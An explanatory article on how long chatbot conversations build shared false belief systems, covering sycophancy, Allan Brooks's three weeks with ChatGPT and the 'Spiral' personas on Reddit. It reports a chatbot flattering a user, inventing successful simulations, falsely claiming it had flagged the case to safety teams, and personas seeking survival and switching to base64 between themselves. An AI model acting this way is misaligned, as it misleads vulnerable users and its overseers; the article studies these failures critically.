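# How long conversations draw language models into escalating shared belief systems

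## How a conversation changes what a language model says

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and similar chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a given text continues. Most conversations with them are short and practical. In a few, which can last for weeks, a person and a chatbot build up false beliefs together, such as that the person has made a world-changing discovery, or that the chatbot has become conscious and chosen this user for a secret task. The chatbot keeps adding to the story well after it should have objected. People usually call such a conversation, or a series of them, a delusional spiral.

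Spirals are rare. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of the clinical literature, reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for a January 2026 paper and found severe distortion of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so spirals still happen often. They are explained partly by the person and partly by how a chat model produces a reply, which is quite different from what chatting with one suggests.

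### The transcript is all the model has

A chat model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless" and uses a knock-knock joke as an example. To get the next line, the programmer sends the whole joke so far: the user's "knock knock", the model's "Who's there?" and the user's "Orange". The model reads all of this and writes one reply, then reads everything again, including that reply, to write the next one. OpenAI can also store the history so that the programmer need not resend it, but the earlier text is still part of the input for every new reply, and the company charges for it.

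A model's *context* is all the text it reads before writing its next reply. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Claude models can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of several long novels. Many of them also keep the reasoning they wrote before earlier replies. When a conversation outgrows the limit, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. As a result, the context can lose a doubt from the first day but keep conclusions from the second week.

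The model has no record of its earlier replies apart from the conversation text it is given. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that programmers can write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, and Claude will continue from there. Experimenters use this to give a model any conversation history they choose.

A chatbot usually receives a *system prompt*, a block of instructions from the company that runs it, before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the core of Claude's system prompt, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his weblog in September 2026 that the model also receives unpublished blocks on memory, web search and other tools, depending on the features in use. On recent Claude models, the company running the chatbot can also add a system instruction during a conversation, with the same authority as the opening one.

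With memory switched on, a new ChatGPT conversation may also draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. When the feature began in April 2024, it was little more than a list of facts to remember. Since April 2025, a background process has also reviewed old chats and written up what seems relevant, and in 2026 OpenAI rebuilt memory around that process, according to its *Dreaming*. Memory can therefore carry beliefs, as well as facts and preferences, from one chat into the next.

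### Defaults, and the pull towards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to act as a particular character that is helpful, polite, careful about harm and honest about being a machine. A model's *defaults* are the character, caution and honesty it shows at the start of an ordinary conversation. They are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and an ordinary conversation does not change those numbers. If the model behaves differently at the five-hundredth message than at the first, the cause is the text in between, plus some randomness in the choice of words. Such a change is called in-context drift.

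A fairly small amount of text can change the character a model answers as. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about a historical person's life, written in the first person without naming the person. The more pairs the context held, the more the model answered as that person. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in 2023, in a passage Augustin and colleagues quote, that a user may coax a chatbot out of its assistant role "deliberately or unwittingly".

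Training also produces *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Perez and colleagues documented it in 2022, and much of the later work has looked for its source in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers according to their preferences. Developers then adjust the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process can encourage sycophancy if raters favor agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters in one of Anthropic's datasets were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

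Training can amplify a slight bias in the ratings, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Idealised training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Sycophancy rises exactly when answers that endorse a false premise have a larger multiplier, on average, than answers that correct it.

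Suppose a model endorses a mistaken theory in 30 replies out of 100, and the average multiplier is 2 for endorsing replies and 1 for correcting ones. The weights become 60 and 70, so after training the model endorses the theory in about 46 replies out of 100. If it had endorsed a claim in only 1 reply out of 100, the same multipliers would raise that to about 2. Training therefore does more damage on claims the model was already unsure about. A model is probably unsure about a user's own theory, which no textbook covers, but it is sure about the shape of the Earth. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured one side in this way, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

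*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) also covers dialogues in which the user's stance emerges over several messages. It describes a 2025 benchmark by Hong and colleagues that measured how soon a model abandons its first position when the user keeps pressing. Models typically did so after a handful of turns.

### Why a model builds on what it has accepted

Agreement alone would leave the user roughly where they started. Augustin and colleagues distinguish it from what they call hyperpersonalized generation, in which the chatbot produces new material from the user's ideas and history. They hypothesize that agreement, hyperpersonalized generation and models' tendency to pick up a user's wording reinforce one another.

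The second tendency follows fairly directly from prediction. If a reply grants, out of politeness or for the sake of argument, that a user's theory might hold, that reply becomes part of the text the model continues. In the books and forum threads the model learned from, an author who treats something as established mostly keeps treating it that way, so the likely continuation takes the premise as given and builds on it. Marks and colleagues, whose 2026 argument Sturgeon and colleagues summarise, explain this in terms of a persona, the character a model speaks as. They argue that the model adopts whichever persona best fits the text so far. If that text reads like the notebook of two collaborators on the verge of a breakthrough, the model continues as a collaborator.

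Language models also carry mistakes forward when no user is flattering them. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can keep to a time period through a chain of related questions. Models did comparatively well on the final question when given a correct context. When they had to rely on their own earlier answers, accuracy dropped quickly as the chains grew longer, and a strict score for whole chains fell to between 0 and 1.5 per cent. A real conversation also has a flattering user, so a correction at the fiftieth turn has to contradict both that person and dozens of the model's own replies. Researchers have since measured how much a model's earlier replies influence its later ones.

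None of this forces a model to agree with the user. Training can also make a model likely to say "I was wrong about this earlier", though how likely varies between models.

Saying that a model far into such a conversation "believes" the theory is shorthand for saying that it asserts the claim, reasons from it, and defends it when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word in much the same way, but their results are a reason to use it cautiously. When a prompt or a set of examples led a model to speak as someone from the past, it would affirm claims such as the existence of an ether that supposedly carries light. Yet the output of their probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of whether a statement is true, changed little. Those role-plays were brief and staged, so they don't show how weeks of conversation would affect the same internal measures.

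### Signs of a shared belief system

A *shared belief system* is a connected set of claims that user and model both treat as true, reuse as premises and keep extending. A reader can identify one from the transcript without guessing what either party felt. The conversation has its own names and vocabulary that an outsider would need explained. Claims first offered as guesses are later used as reasons for further claims, and the stakes rise. When someone raises a doubt, the user or model answers it with an explanation from within the system instead of testing the claim.

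Augustin and colleagues retell a case from press reports that shows most of this. A man asked ChatGPT to scan a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages, and it claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. Another time, his mother got angry when he switched off a printer they shared. The chatbot reportedly called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". This response assumes that there is surveillance and treats an ordinary quarrel as evidence of it.

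Novelists and role-players coin words and raise the stakes in stories they write with chatbots every day, and there is nothing wrong with that. In agreed fiction, both sides treat the story as made up, either can step out of it at any time, and nobody quits a job or stops taking medication because of the plot. The transcript normally contains a request for a story, or a plain answer when the user asks whether any of it is real. If the user asks that in earnest and the model replies in character, the exchange is no longer agreed fiction.

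### Delusion, and the dispute over "AI psychosis"

DSM-5-TR, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, defines a person's delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, uses nearly the same wording but adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. If a user believes they have made a great discovery but gives up the belief after an hour with a physicist, the belief was false but was not a delusion in this sense, because it changed in response to contrary evidence.

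The press calls the phenomenon "AI psychosis", but clinicians dispute the term. Psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disordered thought, whereas the reported cases are mostly delusions. The term also implies that AI is the cause. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, illustrated this problem with a bipolar patient who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it. Heavy chatbot use may be a similar sign, or it may worsen an episode that was coming anyway. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Augustin and colleagues use "AI-associated delusions" and add that no reported case has established causation.

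Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a label can still be useful because it prompts clinicians to ask about chatbot use, allows regulators to count cases and puts pressure on developers. They weigh these benefits against the stigma of a label and the possibility that existing diagnoses already cover the cases.

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed the records of 215,712 mental health patients and classified 28 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In 64 per cent of the 28, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms; it had rarely set off new ones. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no evidence of having used it. The count comes from a single centre and a rating system without clinical validation, and it is probably too low because records include only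 what someone asked about and wrote down. It is relevant to how often people fall ill, but much less so to how the model responds, which can be read in the transcript whatever the user's condition was beforehand.

### An invented exchange

A gardener might tell a chatbot that the tomatoes along the house wall did best this summer, and joke that they must like the internet router on the other side. The model might reply that brick stores the day's heat and releases it at night, which suits tomatoes, and then say that most people would have missed the pattern. The explanation is right, but the model has added a compliment that treats the joke as a serious observation.

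The gardener replies that last year's beans did well there too, and wonders whether the router could matter after all. The model calls this "a fascinating possibility" and from then on refers to it as the wall-signal effect. The gardener had only asked a question, but by naming the effect, the model has introduced the premise that it exists.

The gardener then gives the model the heights of six plants and their distances from the router, and asks how strong the effect is. The model fits a curve, reports a "growth constant" and congratulates the gardener on a discovery. This makes the effect look as if it has been measured. The arithmetic may be correct, but the model does not mention that the plants nearest the router are also nearest the warm wall, so the six heights cannot separate the router's effect from the wall's.

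In the fourth message the gardener reports that his sister thinks it is just the wall. The model gave the same explanation at the start, and that reply is still in the context, followed by two replies about the wall-signal effect. The model now answers that warmth "cannot account for the constant", and that new findings often meet resistance from people close to the discoverer. This second claim is a new defence, which treats the sister's doubt as support for the theory.

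The gardener asks what this might mean for farming. The model replies with a page on regions that cannot afford fertiliser and the harm every lost season would do there, introducing hunger and urgency that were not in his question.

Finally he asks what he should do, and the model drafts a letter to the ministry of agriculture, sets out a schedule of nightly measurements and advises him not to discuss the matter with anyone until he has sent the letter. This gives him a mission and a reason to stop talking to the one person who had offered him the right answer. He has asserted almost nothing himself apart from the joke and some figures from his garden. If he had opened a new chat with memory off and typed in only his sister's remark and the six heights, the reply would most likely have been about the wall.

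## Allan Brooks's 21 days with ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, who ran a small recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi in simple terms. Within about three weeks he believed he had found a new kind of mathematics, that it could break the encryption protecting the world's payments, and that a security agency was probably watching him. His delusional spiral is the best documented because he kept the full transcript and let others study it. The New York Times published an analysis in August 2025. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, Brooks wrote some 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

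Brooks averaged over fourteen hours a day with ChatGPT, which wrote more than eleven words for every one of his. The model could not have read the whole transcript at once, because its million words were too many for the model's context and were split across several conversations. ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI had extended the month before, could carry the theory from one conversation to the next.

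Most of the messages quoted below come from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which Brooks's lawyers wrote for his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The lawyers chose the passages, and their claim that ChatGPT "preyed upon" him is advocacy. The messages, some with a date and time, are better evidence than the lawyers' argument. Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the suit with several others against OpenAI. When the suits were filed, OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Fortune (2025).

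Brooks is also unusual because he voiced his doubts, got out of the spiral, and then went to a newspaper and a court. People who are still in a spiral leave no such public record, and neither do people whose chatbot talked them out of a theory early on. His case can therefore show how a spiral develops, but not how often a model behaves this way.

### From pi to "chronoarithmics"

ChatGPT's first answer was correct. It explained that pi is the distance around a circle divided by the distance across it, and offered to draw a diagram.

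The conversation moved on to number theory and physics, and Brooks remarked that current methods for modelling the world seemed "like a 2D approach to a 4D world". A mathematician would probably have asked what he meant, since physicists routinely work in four dimensions. ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful" and told him he was tapping into one of the deepest tensions between mathematics and physical reality. It was ChatGPT that introduced the claim that Brooks's impression was profound, and it gave no argument for it.

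Within a week of Brooks's first questions about the theory, ChatGPT was urging him to buy a subscription so that they could "collaborate almost like lab partners". It mentioned building tests and preparing for a public presentation, and Brooks bought the subscription. The message also added the idea of a research partnership to the conversation, which the model then used as context for its later replies.

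The theory held that numbers are not static but can "emerge" over time to reflect changing values. The Tech Justice Law Project complaint attributes this idea to Brooks but does not quote the messages in which it took shape, so it is hard to tell how much of it ChatGPT wrote. ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and called it revolutionary. When Brooks asked whether "our temporal math theory" solved many mathematical mysteries, ChatGPT hedged: "If we're right in even a partial sense", the theory might add an entirely new layer to mathematics. But the passage names no mystery that the theory solves and no result that would show it to be wrong. A reader who overlooks the "if" would think Brooks and ChatGPT had made an enormous discovery together.

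### Encryption, warnings and surveillance

Brooks kept asking for proof. ChatGPT ran what it called simulations and reported that they worked. Then it told him that the theory could crack industry-standard encryption. That claim turned an odd idea about numbers into an apparent threat to the world's payment systems, which would need urgent attention.

Shortly before three in the morning on 13 May, Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was "stuck in some role playing loop" and whether all this existed only inside the conversation. ChatGPT said no. It told him he had cracked 1024-bit keys and optimised huge sets of constraints, and it also mentioned familiar chores such as debugging syntax and limiting the number of processes on a Windows machine. Brooks may well have spent his nights debugging, but he had not broken serious encryption, and the familiar chores made the invented feat easier to believe.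 ChatGPT went on to argue that a storytelling engine would not have had him fixing code, and that his struggle "proves it's real". But any program can be hard to debug, including one that does nothing useful. Finally, it told him that the code would still perform if he ran it outside the chat. Running it elsewhere and having someone else check the result was the right test, but ChatGPT announced the outcome without such a test.

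By now Brooks was neglecting his job and forgetting to eat. When he wrote that he was obsessed from waking until he fell asleep, ChatGPT called this "obsession in its purest and most sacred form" and said it was the kind that builds rockets.

According to the Tech Justice Law Project complaint, ChatGPT also urged him to warn others. It helped draft the emails and suggested that he add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile. Brooks, a recruiter, knew how to find the right person to write to. He contacted people at the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among others.

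Brooks got no reply from the organisations he had contacted, most likely because they get a lot of unsolicited email about broken encryption. ChatGPT told him that people were silent because the discoveries were so serious, which made the lack of a reply seem to support the theory, just as a worried reply would have. It also said that "real-time passive surveillance" by at least one national security agency was "now probable", though it had no information about what any agency was doing. It added that he had a "moral obligation" to escalate.

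The theory kept expanding to other subjects. One conversation is titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", and on 19 May ChatGPT mentioned a "Theory of Everything", emergent structures and "resonance" as things Brooks had been talking about. The published extracts don't show whether Brooks or ChatGPT raised these ideas first.

That message was a reply to Brooks's report that his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. ChatGPT first described the brother's view well, saying that from the outside, a man who has barely slept for days and talks about cracking cryptography can look as if he is spiralling. It then dismissed this view because the brother had not been there for the whole process and "doesn't know what I know". It listed reasons why Brooks was not deluded, including that he had asked for peer review, verification and expert opinion. But he had sent most of his requests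 for verification to ChatGPT, which had responded with reassurance.

The conversation already included the sleeplessness, the grand claims and a relative's alarm, and the model had just written the correct interpretation itself. It still offered to help Brooks write a simpler version of the story for his brother.

### More than fifty reality checks

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than fifty times, and by his lawyers' account it reassured him every time. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, clinicians who summarise the case from press reports, also count over fifty reassurances. Some of his questions invited the answer he got, such as "You're not just hyping me up, right", but others did not, as when he asked it to be honest and asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered "Not even remotely crazy" and told him that his questions made people uncomfortable because most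 are taught not to question foundations.

A chat model cannot assess a discovery afresh simply because the user asks whether it is real. The question adds one sentence, with no new facts about encryption or numbers, to a context that treats the discovery as real. To answer correctly, ChatGPT would have had to contradict its own reports of successful simulations and in effect admit that it had made them up. It eventually did, but "yes, it's real" fitted the preceding text much better.

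The answers also carried almost no information about whether the theory was sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT would have reassured Brooks 99 times out of 100 if the theory had been sound and 97 times out of 100 if it had been nonsense. A reassurance should then have multiplied his odds that the theory was sound by only 99/97, or about 1.02. Asking again does not help much, because the second answer depends on the first. Fifty reassurances from one transcript are closer to one opinion repeated than to fifty independent opinions, though they may feel like fifty to someone who badly wants to know.

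Each time Brooks tried to test the belief, he got more reasons for it, and these stayed in the conversation, where later replies could draw on them. The reply of 13 May, for example, added the cracked keys and the argument from hard work.

Brooks needed a test that his program could fail. For example, he could have asked a stranger to encrypt a message with a new key, then checked whether the program could read it. The result would not have depended on ChatGPT's opinion of the program.

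### Gemini's answer, and the newspaper's test

Brooks was growing afraid to trust the people around him, and he described the discoveries and their dangers to another chatbot, Google's Gemini. It replied that the chances of their being true were "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Stunned, he questioned Gemini and other chatbots further and realized that the discoveries were not real.

Brooks's belief only partly fits the psychiatric definition of a delusion. It persisted despite his brother's alarm, but he kept looking for evidence against it. ChatGPT, the source he consulted most, gave him none for three weeks. When another source he took seriously gave him some, he changed his mind.

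The difference between Gemini's answer and ChatGPT's came at least partly from what each had read beforehand. Gemini had seen through the claims when Brooks described them in a new conversation. But when The New York Times had other models continue Brooks's ChatGPT conversation from the middle of the transcript, Gemini slipped into the same behaviour as ChatGPT, according to *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of advanced AI.

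The test does not show that length was responsible. Brooks gave Gemini a description of the claims, whereas the transcript also contained praise, reports of successful simulations and answers to every objection so far. A model that continues a transcript also normally treats the chatbot's earlier replies as its own, so it has to agree with them to be consistent, while Gemini only had to judge someone else's claims. Any of these differences could explain the result, and the newspaper ran its test without the controls of an experiment.

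If Anyone Builds It argues that models' knowledge of right and wrong is poorly connected to their behaviour, since they can explain why nobody should flatter a person who is losing touch with reality but do so anyway. The Brooks case supports that claim, but the essay also says that the AI "just doesn't care". A model that tends to continue in whatever role the preceding text implies would behave in the same way. It would reject the theory when asked about it in a new conversation, and defend it when the preceding text had cast it as a collaborator. The newspaper's test cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

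A new ChatGPT conversation might not have been as fresh as Gemini was, unless Brooks had switched memory off.

### The reports ChatGPT never filed

When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it at first defended the discovery. After a long exchange it conceded that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight" and had failed to break a feedback loop. On the evening of 24 May it told him that none of it had been real, "Not even a little". In a tone that had hardly changed, it also wrote that he had survived a "trial by fire".

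Brooks's lawyers argue that because ChatGPT could list the consequences, such as skipped meals and calls to security agencies, the product and OpenAI were aware of what was happening to him. The list is weak evidence of this, since ChatGPT could have written it from the conversation alone, without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversation. ChatGPT's explanation of its behavior may be roughly right, but it also calls for caution because ChatGPT wrote it at the end of a long argument with Brooks, who was demanding an admission.

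Brooks then asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI's Trust and Safety team. It promised to escalate the conversation "internally right now". In another conversation, it told him that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for proof, it wrote that "multiple critical flags" had gone to two named teams and the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

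All of this was invented. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, published an analysis of the transcripts in October 2025, with Brooks's permission. He told Beatrice Nolan, in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025), that he knew ChatGPT had no such ability when he worked there, but its claims were so adamant that he began to wonder whether it had gained one since. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

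By then Brooks no longer believed in the mathematics, so these claims can't have been a defence of the theory. But the pattern was the same. He needed something to be true, asked ChatGPT whether it was, and got more detail when he pressed for proof. ChatGPT had answered his doubts about the encryption claim the same way eleven days before the 24 May message. A model can evidently drop one false story and start another, so its confession on 24 May was a poor sign that it had returned to its defaults.

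Brooks also wrote to OpenAI himself. He sent several emails before he reached a person, who acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler told Nolan that the company's replies were largely generic or misdirected. They included advice on personalisation settings. Support staff did not pass the case to the Trust and Safety team.

### What Adler measured

Adler also ran some of OpenAI's own safety tools over one of the conversations, the one titled "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", which contains more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The tools were classifiers, programs that label a message according to whether it shows a particular behaviour. His chart, which Tech Justice Law Project reproduces in the complaint, gives these rates:

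| Behaviour | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

In one message from this conversation, ChatGPT told Brooks that his instinct was "dead on" as he considered pressing the National Security Agency harder.

The rates come from Adler's own run afterwards, but the complaint describes the results as though OpenAI's tooling had flagged the messages, which could suggest that it did so in May. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but had not connected their signal to the rest of its safety process. The company replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, partly by encouraging breaks during long sessions.

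The rates are high, but the chart includes no ordinary conversations for comparison. A chatbot helping someone plan a birthday party might also score high on constant positivity. Adler notes in the caption that rates varied between conversations, so the figures do not describe the whole million words.

The chart also doesn't show whether the rates rose as the conversation went on, which would be the most direct evidence of drift. They may not have risen much. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, and only weeks earlier OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The New York Times that the model had been working too hard to agree with Brooks. Near the beginning of the conversation, it was already calling a vague remark incredibly insightful. If ChatGPT was about as agreeable in the first week as in the third, the length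 of the conversation did harm mainly by giving it more extreme claims to agree with, many of which it had made itself.

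## The "Spiral" personas that users carry from chat to chat

Allan Brooks's mathematics included claims that a computer could test. That same spring, other people and their chatbots were building shared belief systems closer to a religion. The chatbot would write that it had awakened, take a name, talk about spirals, recursion and resonance, and ask the user not to let it disappear. The fullest account is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Lopez, a software engineer, called these characters Spiral personas and their belief system Spiralism.

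### What Lopez collected

Lopez went through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. She used no AI in the research in case it tampered with the results. In the comments under her essay, she said she had recorded 115 Reddit cases and guessed that the real number was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands.

She worked mostly from public posts and found only a few transcripts. A post can show that a persona has a name and a manifesto, but usually not whether the user asked for them. In the transcripts, the user had often started with a prompt from the internet billed as a way to awaken the chatbot.

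Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the whole pattern before January 2025, a few after that, and a sharp increase at the start of April. Nearly every case involved ChatGPT, probably running GPT-4o, the model Brooks was using. She suspects an update on 27 March caused the increase, which came before OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory on 10 April and before the notoriously flattering update later that month. The dates fit, but posts about awakened chatbots also give other people the idea of trying to awaken one, so the number of posts could have risen sharply without any change in the model.

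She lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors of having a Spiral persona, but she gives no figures for similar Reddit users who never had one. She shows only that these traits were common among her cases, which is weaker evidence than finding that people with the traits develop Spiral personas more often than people without them.

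### The typical stages

Lopez describes a month-by-month pattern, though she says the order and timing vary a lot. In April a user, sometimes posting from a long-dormant account, reports that ChatGPT has awakened. In May the user introduces the persona on forums about AI sentience, writing a few lines of their own followed by a long statement from the chatbot. Posts about the user's old interests taper off. User and persona call themselves a "dyad", and the relationship often becomes romantic.

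In June, users started projects such as websites, forums and campaigns for AI rights. By July, some accounts were posting almost nothing but AI text, and users were copying messages between pairs of personas so that they could talk. Activity declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Its users campaigned for its return, and the company restored it within days.

Lopez originally called the project "a very consistent development". In her March 2026 update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, she put it at about 30 per cent of cases. That is still high for something that takes so much work, but the life cycle now looks much less uniform than the original essay suggested.

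### What users and personas write

Lopez's cases share some types of text. A *seed* is a short prompt meant to bring out a Spiral persona in somebody else's chatbot. A *spore* is a record of a particular persona, which lets the user restore it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Users also share manifestos about consciousness and recursion, and post some of them in the hope that future models will be trained on them. Lists of AI rights usually include memory and continuity, and personas often use the word "ache" for the lack of continuity between chats.

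Many messages contain rows of emoji and alchemical symbols that supposedly only AIs can read. Lopez gave one of these to several models without any background and asked for a translation. Most gave a vague message about free thought, awareness and community. Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in it, and Kimi K2 produced practical advice about writing down ideas and checking equipment. The symbols seem to convey little more than a mood.

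In another exchange, two personas switched to base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Lopez presumes that their users could no longer follow the conversation, though anyone can decode base64 with a free tool. She decoded the text and found rules against violence and a schedule for posting on social media.

### How a persona outlasts the conversation

An ordinary conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a persona can only return if something puts text about it back into the context. The simplest way is for the user to paste it in.

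*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people, one of whom carried a chatbot's persona from chat to chat. The participant had repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with the chatbot and wanted its personality to persist despite the safeguards. At their request, the chatbot wrote a ritual message to maintain it, which the participant pasted into many conversations and kept revising. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and told the participant, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

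The participant could take the familiar voice as a sign that someone had survived the end of the last chat, and the chatbot encouraged this interpretation. With each revision, the participant could also keep the wording that brought the voice back most reliably. A detailed description of a grumpy lighthouse keeper would also bring him back in every new chat, without anyone surviving between chats.

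In this log, the user asked for the message, a detail that a public post might have left out. The log also centres on sexual role-play, which Lopez found did not seem to be a factor in her cases. One participant is too few to settle the question, but people are probably less willing to post sexual conversations on Reddit.

In a comment on Lopez's essay, a user who had been through a months-long episode describes a similar technique. They passed transcripts between several models, then asked the AI to condense itself into a "personality sigil" shorter than a full transcript. The user says this text restored the same persona in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Kimi and an earlier version of Claude, but that models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it. This is one person's recollection, though CivAI also reports successful transfers to most of the major models.

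Memory features can carry a persona into new chats without the user pasting anything. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested models on generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. Models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chat itself, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation, possibly because a short note keeps the user's belief and omits the objection that followed. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a stored belief can shape answers to questions that don't mention it, over many sessions. These studies concern ordinary false beliefs, but a memory system would carry a note that the user's assistant is an awakened being named Nova into new chats in the same way.

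Whether the text loads automatically also seems to matter. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied texts that persuade AI agents (models that can use files and other tools) to adopt an idea or carry out an action and then pass the text on. In one set-up, two agents exchanged messages, and then the software wiped their context. Only their files survived, including one that the software loaded into the system prompt of the next session. When the text called for an action, agents that had saved it in this file passed it on in 55 per cent of attempts. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17 per cent, mostly because they failed to bring it up properly with the next agent. The agents chose where to save the text, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

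Public posts carry a persona to other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and found that about half worked, but she doesn't say how often an ordinary mystical prompt would have done the same. Personas can also spread more slowly through training. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) note in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* that extreme online discussion of AI can become training data for later models.

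*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) shows how researchers could test this. Sydney was the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and people have written about it ever since. The study collected 4,536 fairy tales from 12 models, which received either no system prompt, the original Bing instructions or just a sentence telling them that they were Sydney. If the name alone brings out the persona, the model must have learned about it in training. Researchers could run the same test with the name of a well-known Spiral persona.

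### Where the mythology comes from

The simplest explanation is that the model infers a role. A user who asks in mystical language whether anyone is in there has written the opening of a familiar kind of story, and the model continues it. Lopez noticed that some personas opposed Spiralism and seemed to mirror their users' own opinions, as this explanation would predict. But it does not explain why so many people's chatbots talked about spirals and resonance in particular. Users of several companies' chatbots kept encountering the same vocabulary, according to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*.

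Selection might have produced that vocabulary. Users share the seeds that work and forget the others, so the wording that best brings out a persona should become more common. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran an artificial version of this process. A language model wrote texts meant to spread among agents, the researchers kept the most successful, and the model rewrote those for another round. Talk of resonance, consciousness and "nodes" kept appearing, even in texts about saving whales.

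To test whether selection was responsible, they had the same model write new texts that had been through no rounds. Resonance language appeared in 29 per cent of the new texts and 22 per cent of the successful ones. Science-fiction talk of nodes appeared in 86 per cent of the new texts and 79 per cent of the successful ones. Selection had not made either theme more common. The model already associated both themes with ideas that spread, as did most of the other models tested, though not Llama 3.3.

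Spiral users may be prompting some of the pleas for survival by constantly talking to their chatbots about lost memory. When the researchers reworded their instructions to remove explicit mentions of memory being wiped, the share of new texts about consciousness or persistence fell from 96 to 53 per cent.

Mystical wording helped texts spread to some extent. When Papadopoulos and colleagues removed it, the texts spread less well on average, especially those with a harmful message, though some plain versions still spread well. Users could therefore have strengthened the mystical style of Spiral seeds by choosing which ones to pass on, after the models had supplied that style.

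Imitation of other Spiral posts can explain later cases better than the first ones. A commenter on Lopez's essay argued that Claude Sonnet 4, which drifts into similar themes when talking to another copy of itself, probably had no training text from after January 2025. If so, it could not have learned these themes from the April posts, though it could have learned them from mysticism, science fiction and earlier chatbots' writings that were already online.

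Lopez also considered whether the personas have something like goals. She thought the harmful behaviour had most likely emerged without malice, but she took seriously the possibility that the personas were deliberately trying to spread. People with very different interests ended up posting about the same things, and some were upset to find that others had "their" insights too. In March 2026, she wrote in CivAI's article that she had found no plausible explanation for where Spiralism came from.

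The shared themes are weak evidence of a goal, because all these people were using much the same model. If thousands of people had asked it for a poem about the sea, they would also have got similar poems. Asking to be preserved is also part of the role, since awakened machines in fiction generally fear being switched off. Better evidence would be a persona that kept working towards its own survival without encouragement from the user or the earlier text. Reddit posts can't provide that, because a person chose to publish each one.

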